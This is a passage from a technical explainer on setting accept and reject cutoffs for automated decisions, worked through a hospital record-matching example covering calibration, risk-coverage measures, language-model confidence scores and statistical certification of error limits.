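Under a single limit on pooled error, the two cutoffs have to be set together. Franc and colleagues proved that coverage is highest when all cases are ranked by risk, whether they would be accepted or rejected, and automated from the safest upwards until the average error reaches the limit. Both cutoffs then fall at the same level of risk, so a program that rejects below 0.04 should accept above 0.96.

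The next table adds the hospital's ranges in that order.

| Range added | Risk in that range | Automatic decisions so far | Errors so far | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 | 0.10% |
| F | 1% | 6,200 | 8 | 0.13% |
| B | 4% | 8,200 | 88 | 1.07% |
| E | 6% | 8,500 | 106 | 1.25% |
| C | 25% | 9,500 | 356 | 3.75% |
| D | 30% | 10,000 | 506 | 5.06% |

Suppose the error limit is 1%. This allows 62 errors among the 6,200 pairs in A and F, which contain only 8, so 54 more are allowed. Automating a pair from B adds 0.04 expected errors and raises the allowance by 0.01, so each pair uses 0.03 of the remaining 54. We can therefore automate 1,800 of the 2,000 pairs in B, which brings coverage to 80%.

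A pair from E uses 0.05 instead. If the hospital automated all 300 pairs in E first, it would have room for only 1,300 from B, or 1,600 in total. The program should therefore take pairs from B before any from E. Mistakes in E are false merges and mistakes in B are only missed matches, but pooled error counts them equally.

The riskiest pairs that the rule automates have a risk of 4%, four times the limit. Franc and colleagues show that the risk threshold is never below the limit. Easy cases lower the average risk, which lets the best rule also automate cases that are riskier than the limit.

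With a 2% limit, the hospital can automate A, F, B and E, plus 278 pairs from C if it treats all pairs in C alike. One in four of the decisions on those 278 pairs is wrong. The 2% figure is correct for the program as a whole, but it doesn't measure the risk for a patient whose records fall near the cutoff. To keep the risk of every automatic decision at or below 2%, the hospital needs cutoffs of 0.02 and 0.98. Only A and F are then automated, and coverage falls from 88% to 62%.

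Franc and colleagues also proved that limiting pooled error, fixing coverage and assigning a loss to each review all lead to the same kind of rule, with one threshold on risk. Every limit on pooled error therefore implies how many reviews an error is worth. That number is 25 at the 1% limit and only four at the 2% limit, and it is the same for missed matches and false merges. Neither limit suits a hospital that values a false merge at 50 reviews. The hospital can limit the average weighted error instead, since the proof also covers unequal losses. The program then automates cases in order of expected harm, lowest first, and the cutoffs no longer have to be symmetrical.

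### Spending a fixed number of reviews

Many operators have a fixed number of staff, so they can't choose how many cases to review. If all errors count equally, it is best to review the cases with the highest risk first, which are those with *p* closest to 0.5. For the hospital, the order is D, then C, then E. With the prices used earlier, E moves ahead of C, because reviewing a pair in E avoids an expected loss of 3, while reviewing one in C avoids 2.5.

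Muric and Minton built their framework around this problem, looking for the two cutoffs that give the best result within the review budget. But they formally maximise the expected number of true positives that the program or the reviewers find. False accepts don't reduce this number, so the program could maximise it by accepting every case and reviewing none. In a footnote, they suggest counting all correct decisions instead, which fixes this flaw.

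The upper cutoff cancels out of the formula for the number of true positives, because a true positive counts the same whether the program accepts it or a reviewer does. This is why the number hardly depends on the upper cutoff in their simulations. The flaw also affects how they read this result, which they attribute to the large share of true positives with scores near 1.

Muric and Minton's other simulations use more informative measures. They combined 30 lower cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.50 with 30 upper cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.99, and ran each combination 100 times on each of three sets of scores, one balanced, one mostly high and one mostly low. In the balanced set, a small amount of review quickly increased precision, the share of accepted cases that are truly positive. Recall, the share of positives found, improved more slowly.

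The system needed much more review to reach the same F1 when most scores were low than when most were high. This seems to be because F1 ignores correct rejections, so the same number of errors lowers it more when positives are rare. Muric and Minton attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but the two sets appear to be mirror images, built from the same two curves with the weights swapped, so the classifier would be equally confident in both.

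Maximizing F1 also changes which cases should be reviewed. Muric and Minton cite a result that the single cutoff that maximizes F1 equals half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the maximum F1 is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.40. Reviews are then most valuable around a lower score than when the goal is the fewest errors, and the review band need not be symmetrical.

Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers to isolate the effects of the cutoffs, the scores and the budget, which guarantees that an extra review never does harm. Even a small, constant error rate among reviewers can move the cutoffs a long way. If the hospital's staff misjudge 4% of matches and 4% of non-matches, the average cost of a review rises from 1 to 3 − 1.6*p*, mostly because of false merges. This is still a straight line, so two cutoffs are still best, but the lower one rises from 0.10 to 0.26 and the upper one falls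 from 0.98 to 0.97. Rejecting all of range C would then cost 2,500, slightly less than the 2,600 it would cost to review it.

### Where two cutoffs stop being best

All these results assume that the program uses the true probabilities, or at least the true likelihood ratios. In practice it has to estimate them. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimates are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

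Suppose the hospital's classifier is overconfident about matches, so that pairs scored 0.98 match only 95% of the time. Accepting such a pair costs 2.5 on average, more than a review, so the upper cutoff has to rise. The lower cutoff can stay where it is if low scores are accurate. Chow's single threshold doesn't allow this correction because changing it moves both cutoffs.

The operator can also choose cutoffs by their measured error rates, without treating the score as a probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does this with the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly accepted at every possible cutoff. Two points on the curve give the two cutoffs. In theory this is equivalent to Chow's rule, but it only requires a score that ranks cases correctly. If the ranking is wrong, as it might be for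 records from a clinic with unfamiliar names, moving the cutoffs won't make the rule optimal. Neither will converting scores to probabilities with a method that keeps the same ranking.

The proofs also treat each pair separately, although decisions about pairs can conflict. Suppose the hospital links its files to a clinic's and neither set has duplicates, so each clinic record can match at most one hospital record. If two hospital records closely resemble the same clinic record, Fellegi and Sunter's rule may link both, implying that the two hospital records belong to one person. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, argues that the rule is no longer optimal in this case, because whether to link a pair also depends on the other candidates.

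A common remedy, which Sadinle traces to Matthew Jaro's 1989 work, is to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score and then apply the cutoffs to its pairs. But if three candidates are equally good, this method picks one arbitrarily, and that pair's score can still pass the upper cutoff.

Sadinle instead calculates the probability that a record matches each candidate, or none of them, and these probabilities add up to 1. With three equally good candidates, none can be above one third, so the record goes to a person. Sadinle's cutoffs resemble the cost formulas above, with an extra penalty for linking a record to the wrong partner when the right one exists. Suppose that mistake costs 60, since it is both a false merge and a missed match. With the hospital's other prices, the program should link a record to its best candidate only if:

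probability of that candidate > 0.98 + 0.2 × probability of any other candidate

A candidate with a match probability of 0.981 passes if the remaining 0.019 is all on "no match", but not if 0.015 of that remainder is on another record. Two pairs with the same match probability can therefore be treated differently, which can't happen with a fixed cutoff on that probability.

The same thing happens when reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Staff may easily recognise a changed surname but do no better than the program at telling twins apart, even when both pairs have a score of 0.70. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's setting in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case. If the hospital could estimate this cost, including the harm from likely reviewer mistakes, it would send a pair to staff only when review cost less than either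 automatic answer. It might then let the program decide on the twins, or phone their family, and send the changed surname to a clerk.

Some methods learn from data which cases to hand to a person, or to which of several people. Muric and Minton cite a 2023 proof by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues that finding the best combination of a linear classifier and a linear rule for handing over cases is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can find it efficiently for every large problem. These methods also need data on how reviewers perform on different kinds of cases. Without such data, a hospital can't tell which pairs its staff would judge better than the program, so it has little choice but to decide by the score.

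## What the score must get right: ranking and calibration

A cutoff divides cases only by their score, so the number of pairs the hospital can automate within an error limit depends on how the score ranks them. Calibration, the agreement between scores and actual match rates, matters only for some ways of choosing cutoffs.

### Ranking determines coverage

Suppose a vendor's software gives every pair a score of 0.1166, the hospital's base rate. This score is perfectly calibrated, because 11.66% of the pairs with that score match. But every pair falls on the same side of any cutoff, so the hospital can only reject them all, merge them all or send them all to staff. Either of the first two would exceed a 2% limit on pooled error, so staff must review every pair and coverage is zero.

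Suppose another vendor's software gives every match 0.51 and every non-match 0.50. These scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but a cutoff at 0.505 classifies all 10,000 pairs correctly.

If the hospital tunes its cutoffs on labelled pairs, it can ignore calibration. If the software squared every score, range F would start at 0.9604 instead of 0.98. Staff looking for a cutoff that keeps false merges at 1% would then find 0.9604 and accept the same 200 pairs. Any strictly increasing rescaling would select the same pairs, because it leaves them all in the same order.

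This is true only if the hospital tunes the two cutoffs separately. A rule that accepts above 0.96 and rejects below 0.04 treats those two decisions as equally risky. Squaring the scores turns them into 0.92 and 0.0016, which makes the rejection look far safer than the acceptance, although neither pair has changed.

### When scores have to be probabilities

Calibration matters when the hospital calculates its cutoffs from costs. When a miss cost as much as 10 reviews and a false merge as much as 50, the formulas gave cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.98. If the scores were squared, the 0.10 cutoff would correspond to an original score of 0.32. The hospital would then reject pairs with up to a 32% chance of matching. Each rejection would have an expected cost of up to 3.2 reviews, compared with 1 for reviewing the pair.

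Calibration also matters when the same reviewers handle cases from several classifiers. If a hospital group uses one program for adults and another for newborns, a score of 0.90 has to mean the same in both. The problem can arise even among versions of one classifier. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) used five versions, each with its own rescaling, and notes that ranking all their predictions together can give noticeably different results from ranking each version's separately.

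The third use is predicting errors without labels, as Muric and Minton did for their company's record-matching system. If the 200 pairs in range F have an average score of 0.99, the hospital expects two false merges. But if only 95% of the pairs match, there will be ten, and the hospital can't tell that from the scores alone.

### Census cutoffs that missed their targets

An early test of record matching found good ranking and very poor calibration. In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin used data from a 1986 test census in Los Angeles to examine Fellegi and Sunter's method of setting cutoffs. The US Census Bureau had matched the census records to a later survey to estimate how many people the census missed. The operator entered a tolerable rate of false matches, and the program calculated a cutoff from its estimated probabilities. Belin compared the entered rate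 with the share of declared matches that were actually false.

| Rate the operator asked for | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.27% |
| 1% | 6.02% |
| 0.1% | 4.97% |
| 0.01% | 3.65% |
| 0.001% | 2.24% |
| 0.0001% | 0.67% |

To get the false-match rate below 1%, the operator had to set a target of one in a million. Belin attributes this to Fellegi and Sunter's independence assumption. Relatives, for example, often share both a surname and an address, so multiplying the probabilities of sharing each one makes a false match look much rarer than it is.

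The difference in denominators probably contributed too. Fellegi and Sunter's limit applies to the share of non-matches that the program accepts, while Belin divided false matches by declared matches. These two rates would differ even if the probabilities were perfect.

But the score ranked pairs well. When the operator asked for an error rate of 3%, the program declared 15,816 matches, of which 980 were false. When the operator asked for one in a million, it declared 14,175, of which 95 were false. The stricter cutoff removed 885 false matches and only 756 true ones. With labelled pairs, the Bureau could have found that cutoff directly. In practice, its staff looked through a printed list and put the cutoff where the pairs began to look dissimilar.

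Belin proposed learning the typical distributions of scores for true and false matches from a city with labelled pairs, then fitting a mixture of the two to the scores from a new city. In St Louis, at a cutoff where 1.24% of declared matches were false, this method predicted 1.39%. In Los Angeles, at a cutoff where 0.77% were false, it predicted 3.30%. Both predictions were too high, but Belin warns that this is not guaranteed elsewhere.

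### Three ways to calibrate a score

The common calibration methods learn a rescaling from labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. They differ in how flexible the rescaling is.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*. In the version that Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, use, the steps are:

1. Convert the score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)).
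2. Multiply by *a* and add *b*.
3. Convert the result *z* back to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*).

A computer searches for the *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable. If it finds *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.95 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.12. If the scores are already calibrated, the best fit is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which leaves the scores unchanged.

Platt scaling also works on raw scores, without the first step, so it can be used on Fellegi and Sunter's sum of logarithms. If the fields were independent, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be the logarithm of the base-rate odds (with natural logarithms throughout). If the fields overlap, the sum counts the same evidence twice, and an *a* below 1 can partly correct for this.

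Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled pairs by score and gives each match a 1 and each non-match a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average. It repeats this with the merged groups until the values never fall. For example, five pairs with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 end up with probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The second and third pairs are now tied, so no cutoff can separate them.

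Temperature scaling comes from neural networks, which produce a raw number for each possible answer before turning these numbers into probabilities. It divides the raw numbers by one constant, the temperature, chosen to make the validation labels most probable. With two possible answers, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by the temperature, which is Platt scaling with *b* fixed at zero. A temperature of 2 turns 0.98 into 0.875 and 0.02 into 0.125. Temperature scaling can correct a classifier that is too confident in both directions, but not one that overestimates the probability of a match at every score.

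### Why average calibration hides the extremes

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They divide the scores into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and take the absolute difference between the average score and the share of positives in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of cases.

This average is a poor measure of calibration in the accept band, because only 2% of the hospital's pairs have the very high scores in range F. If F's scores averaged 0.99 but only 90% of its pairs matched, a tenth of the automatic merges would be false. With F as its own bin, this gap would add only 0.0018 to the expected calibration error. With ten equal bins, F would share a bin with E, and scores that are too low in E could cancel out scores that are too high in F.

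The reject band has many pairs, but its calibration errors are tiny in absolute terms. Suppose the scores in range A averaged 0.001 but 0.5% of its pairs matched. The software would miss 30 matches there instead of 6. The missed-positive rate from range A would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, but the expected calibration error would rise by only 0.0024.

The calibration methods have similar trouble at the extremes. Platt scaling fits its two parameters to all 10,000 pairs, 9,800 of which score below 0.98. Isotonic regression follows the top of the scale more closely, but it has few pairs there. If the 60 highest-scoring labelled pairs all match, isotonic regression gives them a match probability of exactly 1. All 60 are more likely than not to match even if each has a 1% chance of being a non-match.

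An operator who relies on calibrated scores should compare expected and actual errors separately in each score band where decisions are automated. When errors are rare, this comparison requires many labelled cases.

### Risk-coverage curves and their summaries

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score ranks decisions. To draw one, we start with the decision the classifier is most confident about, add the others in order of decreasing confidence, and plot the pooled error against coverage. We already calculated points on the hospital's curve when we added its ranges from safest to riskiest. The rightmost point at or below an error limit gives the highest coverage within that limit.

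To compare many classifiers, researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the average pooled error over every possible coverage, from one case to all of them. The hospital's AURC is about 0.70% if pairs within each range are in random order. *ShiftGuard* (2026) makes the same assumption for tied scores, so that the result does not depend on the order in which cases are stored.

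AURC gives confident mistakes much more weight than unconfident ones. A confident mistake is included in the pooled error at almost every coverage, and at low coverage that error is averaged over very few cases. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for the weight, which equals −ln(*r*), where *r* is the share of cases the classifier is at least as confident about as it is about the mistake.

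Traub and colleagues argue that AURC overweights confident mistakes so much that a better system can score worse. They propose averaging their generalized risk (mistakes divided by all cases) instead, and call the result AUGRC. It gives each mistake a weight of 1 − *r*.

| Position of the mistake | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by confidence | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |
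| Bottom 1% by confidence | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The hospital's AUGRC is 0.59%. This is the chance that the software would automatically decide a pair and get it wrong, if the pair and the coverage were picked at random. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the methods on five of them.

Despite this criticism, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a measure based on AURC because it focuses on low coverage, where AUGRC gives less weight to errors. The measure, excess AURC, is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering, which puts every mistake last. For the hospital, this is 0.70% − 0.13% = 0.57%. In the malware tests, excess AURC and AUGRC ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

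An operator with a fixed error limit doesn't need these averages. A method that is best at 50–70% coverage can have a good area and still be worse than another method at 80% (*Not Just How Much, But Where*, 2026). The hospital should compare classifiers by the coverage each achieves within its error limits, including the separate ones for false merges and missed matches.

### The gap to perfect ordering

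Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real scores fall short of a perfect ordering. The hospital's classifier is right on 94.94% of pairs when it decides them all. If it ranked every correct decision above every wrong one, it could automate 94.94% of pairs with no errors, and its pooled error at 95% coverage would be 0.06%. Its actual pooled error at that coverage is 3.75%, which is 3.7 percentage points higher.

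They prove an upper bound on this gap, made up of five parts:

- Some cases are ambiguous. Two records of twins may contain nothing that tells them apart.
- The classifier may be too simple to make the best decision from the information it has.
- The score may rank some doubtful decisions above safer ones.
- A finite sample gives an imprecise measurement of the gap.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or new cases may differ from the training data.

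A perfect ordering is therefore unrealistic for most systems. If range D contains pairs that really have a 70% chance of matching, no score can separate the matches from the non-matches without more information.

The printed formula for the second part seems to contain a mistake. It compares the probability that the classifier is right with the probability that the answer is yes, when it should use the probability that the best possible answer is right. For a correct rejection of a pair with a 0.1% chance of matching, it compares 99.9% with 0.1% and gives a large error where there is none. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the parts interact, so we can't divide a measured gap neatly among them.

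Their experiments broadly support this. On artificial data and photographs, noisier data lowered the accuracy of automatic decisions, and larger networks came closer to perfect ordering. They found the same with two of Google's Gemma 3 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The excess AURC was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for the larger one. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, which probably put many questions that models get wrong into the noisiest quarter.

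The calibration experiments used networks of three sizes and photographs from 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the expected calibration error but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the decisions.

Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence only when there are three or more possible answers, so it can't do so in record matching, which has two. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, it lowers the confidence in one prediction from 0.576 to 0.411 and in another from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second moves ahead. They calculate that such swaps are rare.

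Other kinds of recalibration can reorder predictions more, but the new order is sometimes worse. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) adjusted eye-disease classifiers for a new mix of diseases. When the images included only diseases the classifiers could predict, the adjustment lowered excess AURC for every system on one outside dataset but raised it for six of eight on another.

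Ranking and calibration can each get worse on new data. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they distorted photographs more severely, and that it also widened on tissue images from a different hospital. In the eye-disease study, a cutoff chosen for 95% accuracy gave 94.7% on test images from the original source. On the two outside datasets it gave 85.0% and 66.5%, even though coverage also fell.

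Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a better ranking was possible by training a second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal activity. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score is leaving out useful information. The second network gained little on an easy set of photographs. On two harder sets, it gained a lot over ordinary confidence scores, with or without temperature scaling, but not over the five-network average.

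### Confidence scores from language models

Language models can state how confident they are, but Alves and Vermeersch found these statements almost useless for triage. They had Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked for a phrase from a given passage. It got 81% right. They then compared several confidence scores by how many answers each score let them accept automatically at a given accuracy. There was no reject band, so all other answers went to a person.

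The trained probe in the table is a linear classifier that takes as input the model's internal activity after the model has written an answer. The two text models take only the passage, question and answer as input. Token probability is the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Laya is a separate program built to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The ROC area is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

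| Confidence score | Expected calibration error | ROC area | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text model (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text model (linear) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
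| Gemma grading its answer in a separate step | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma's confidence, stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma's stated confidence looked well calibrated, but it took only eight distinct values, and nearly all answers had the same one. This is close to giving every case the base rate, and no cutoff produced a group of answers that was even 90% correct.

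Scores can take many distinct values and still rank answers too poorly to automate many of them. Laya's scores covered a continuous range and were well calibrated across it, but too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong, so it could automate only 0.2% of answers at 95% accuracy.

The probe had a much higher calibration error because its scores were too low. Platt scaling reduced that error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. A monotonic rescaling could not have improved the ranking of answers by Gemma's stated confidence.

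Alves and Vermeersch chose the cutoffs in the table on the same answers they used to measure accuracy. As a check, they chose cutoffs on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The probe met all three targets with almost the same coverage. The linear text model, with a cutoff chosen for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, an error rate nearly twice the 3% allowed.

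The probe did worse on six sets of questions it had not been trained on, where Gemma got 65% right. Even with a new cutoff chosen on those same answers, the probe could automate only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy. No other score could automate more than 0.4%. All these results come from one small model, which is probably worse at judging its own answers than a larger one would be. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that paid for the study.

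Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a similar advantage for probes on questions about company accounts. Wang asked three language models the same questions repeatedly and looked at answers that all eight further attempts agreed with. Between 15% and 23% of these answers were wrong. Across all the answers in this group, right and wrong, a probe had an ROC area of 0.70–0.77, compared with 0.55–0.62 for the best single score based on the model's output.

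If staff reviewed the 20% of one model's answers that the probe rated least reliable, they would catch 45% of the model's errors. They would catch 37% if they chose the same number of answers by asking the model whether each was true, and 20% if they chose at random. But the model got about 30% of questions wrong, so even with the probe, about a fifth of the unreviewed answers would be wrong. For another of the three models, the probe caught no more errors than a trained combination of output-based scores. Probes trained on one set of financial questions did worse on another, so an operator would have to train a new probe for each task.

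### Does a specialised method rank better?

Researchers have designed many classifiers to abstain. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. Some methods add "abstain" as an extra answer during training, some train a separate part of the network to select cases, and others calculate a confidence score from an ordinary classifier.

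An ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks, ranked first at every reported coverage, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied for the top. On two-class datasets at 70% coverage, the ensemble's error was about 36.5% of the error from always predicting the most common class, compared with 36.3% when using the highest probability from a single ordinary network. A specialised method may therefore add little for a problem like the hospital's.

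Pugnana and colleagues also tested 16 of the methods with an error limit instead of a fixed coverage, using an algorithm meant to keep errors below the limit with high confidence. The methods had little trouble with loose limits. When the limit was a tenth of the error from always predicting the most common class, the ensemble automated 48% of cases and its average error was about a third of the limit. The worst method's average error was almost three times the limit.

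Most methods also sent the rarer class to people more often. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved its share among automatic decisions at 70% coverage. The same happens at the hospital, where matches are 11.7% of all pairs but only 3.5% of those decided automatically under the 82% policy.

The methods also handled images of random noise poorly. A good method should decline to classify any of them, but none did so on every dataset. Even the best method, which measures uncertainty across an ensemble, classified 22% of them on average. Hendrickx and colleagues described this problem, in which a score reflects how ambiguous an input is but not how unfamiliar it is.

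Later work does not overturn these results. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports lower errors than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, two of the 18 methods, on three image datasets. But in the benchmark, both did significantly worse than the best methods at some coverages. Rabanser and Papernot's results also favour ensembles. However, the benchmark did not include text, and the choice of score seems to matter much more for language models. At 95% accuracy, Alves and Vermeersch's probe automated four times as many answers as token probability.

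## Setting the cutoffs on validation data

The hospital can set its cutoffs by trying many combinations on labelled pairs and keeping the one that automates the most decisions within its error limits. This search is simple, but it is harder to tell whether the chosen cutoffs will stay within the limits on new records, because the search favours cutoffs that happened to do well on the labelled pairs.

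### Splitting the labelled pairs

The hospital needs labelled pairs for up to four jobs, and each pair should do only one of them:

1. training the classifier
2. calibrating its scores, if the hospital needs them as probabilities
3. choosing the cutoffs
4. testing the chosen cutoffs once, at the end

Pairs that involve the same patient should all go into the same part, or the final test will include near-copies of pairs the hospital has already used. The hospital should also run the final test only once on a given set of pairs. If it dislikes the result, moves a cutoff and tests again on the same pairs, it has used those pairs to choose the cutoff.

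*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which covers language models that screen out malicious inputs, splits its data in a similar way. One part helps generate candidate instructions for the model, a second is used to choose among them and certify the result, and a third is used only for the final evaluation.

### The search

```
sort the labelled pairs by score
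best = automate nothing (coverage 0)

for each candidate lower cutoff l:
  for each candidate upper cutoff u, with u >= l:
    R = pairs with score < l       (automatic rejections)
    A = pairs with score >= u      (automatic merges)
    misses       = true matches in R
    false_merges = non-matches in A

    if false_merges / size(A)      > accept-band limit:   skip
    if misses / size(R)            > reject-band limit:   skip
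    if misses / all true matches   > missed-match limit:  skip

    coverage = (size(R) + size(A)) / all pairs
    if coverage > coverage of best: best = (l, u)

return best
```

An empty band counts as free of errors. The hospital's written limits were 2% for wrong merges, 2% for wrong rejections and 1% for missed matches. If the candidate cutoffs are the edges of ranges A to F, there are 28 combinations, and the search returns cutoffs of 0.02 and 0.98. These automate A and F, for a coverage of 62%.

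A finer set of candidate cutoffs usually gives more coverage. A cutoff could go between any two neighbouring scores, so 10,000 scored pairs allow about 50 million combinations of two cutoffs. Sorting the pairs by score makes the search manageable, because the program can keep running totals of matches and look up each band's errors instead of recounting them. If each limit applies to only one band, the program can also search for each cutoff separately, which leaves about 20,000 candidates. A coarse grid of several hundred combinations, like those that Atri and Muric and Minton used, is often enough.

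### Why the winner looks better than it is

A measured error rate depends partly on chance. Suppose 300 labelled pairs score above some upper cutoff, and the true rate of false merges there is 2.5%. About 38% of the time, the hospital will find six or fewer false merges and so measure an error rate of 2% or less. The search will then choose this cutoff over a stricter one that really meets the limit, because the looser cutoff gives more coverage. Since the search rejects cutoffs whose measured error happens to be too high, the measured error of the cutoff it chooses is too low on average.

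Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) call this a winner's curse in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*. For rules that can treat *k* groups of scores separately, they show that the bias of the best-looking rule grows with the square root of *k* ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of labelled cases. Four times as many groups therefore require four times as many labels to keep the bias the same.

Even a search over one cutoff has this problem, because it loosens the cutoff until the measured error reaches the limit, where the true error is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. This probably explains part of the rise in error that Atri saw between validation and test clauses.

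### An upper bound on the true error

The hospital can protect itself by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. For right-or-wrong decisions, the standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the highest the true error rate could be before a result this good became unlikely.

Range F has 2 false merges in 200 pairs. If the true rate were 3.1%, the hospital would find two or fewer about 5% of the time, and less often at any higher rate. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3.1%. This is above the 2% limit, so the hospital can't certify F even though its measured error is only 1%.

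In general, for *k* errors in *n* independent cases, the bound is the value of *b* that solves

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 5%. With no errors this reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. To certify a 2% limit, the hospital needs:

| False merges found | Labelled pairs needed |
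|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

The hospital can label far fewer pairs by drawing them at random from F alone. Only 2% of all pairs fall in F, so getting 313 of them from a random sample of all pairs would take a sample of more than 15,000. But 313 would be too few to plan for. If F's true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding at most two errors in 313 pairs is only 39%. With 1,000 pairs, the hospital can find up to 12 errors and still certify the limit, and F would pass about 79% of the time at the same error rate.

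The reject band is easier because it is so large. Under the 82% policy it contains 86 missed matches in 8,000 pairs, a measured error rate of 1.08%. The upper bound on the error rate is about 1.3%, well within the limit.

For the limit on missed matches, the sample is the 1,166 true matches, not all 10,000 pairs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does the same with malicious inputs. Rejecting only range A misses 6 of the 1,166, or 0.51%, but the upper bound is 1.01%, just over the 1% limit. The best cutoffs from the search therefore fail two of the hospital's three limits on these data when it requires 95% confidence. A slightly lower cutoff that misses five matches instead of six would lower the bound to 0.90%.

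The choice of bound can decide whether a band passes. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*) to the measured rate. It works for any loss between 0 and 1, but the margin is the same whether errors are rare or common. It gives 9.7% for F and 2.4% for the reject band. The 2.4% is over the limit, while the exact bound for that band is well under it. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) also finds Clopper-Pearson about twice as tight when errors are rare. The paper says the Clopper-Pearson bound holds with a probability of exactly 1 − δ, but the probability is at least 1 − δ, because the number of errors must be a whole number.

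### Testing many cutoffs, or two bands

A 95% bound can fail 5% of the time for each cutoff the hospital tests. If the hospital tested 20 bad cutoffs on 20 separate samples, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 64%. Cutoffs tested on the same pairs tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that chance, but it can still be far above 5%.

The simplest solution is to choose the cutoffs on one set of pairs and calculate the bounds on another. Only one combination is then tested, so no correction is necessary. The drawback is that each step uses fewer labels.

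The other option is to use the same pairs for both and test each candidate more strictly. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 100 possible upper cutoffs, the δ for each falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the number of error-free merges needed to certify a 2% limit rises from 149 to 377.

Whether the hospital needs to correct for testing two bands depends on what it does when one fails. If it launches only when both pass, it can test each at the full 5%, because a wrong launch requires a bad band to pass, and any given bad band has at most a 5% chance of passing. If it instead closes a band that fails and runs the other alone, it has two chances to open a bad band, so it should test each at 2.5%. F's upper bound then rises to 3.6%, while the reject band's bound stays at about 1.3%.

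Cieślak and Czyżewski study the reverse problem, in which an auditor wants to disprove a vendor's claim that its software can meet a given error limit at a given coverage with some permitted choice of cutoffs. The auditor must show that every permitted choice fails. This needs no correction for multiple testing, however many choices there are. If the claim is true, at least one choice works, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only by wrongly rejecting that choice.

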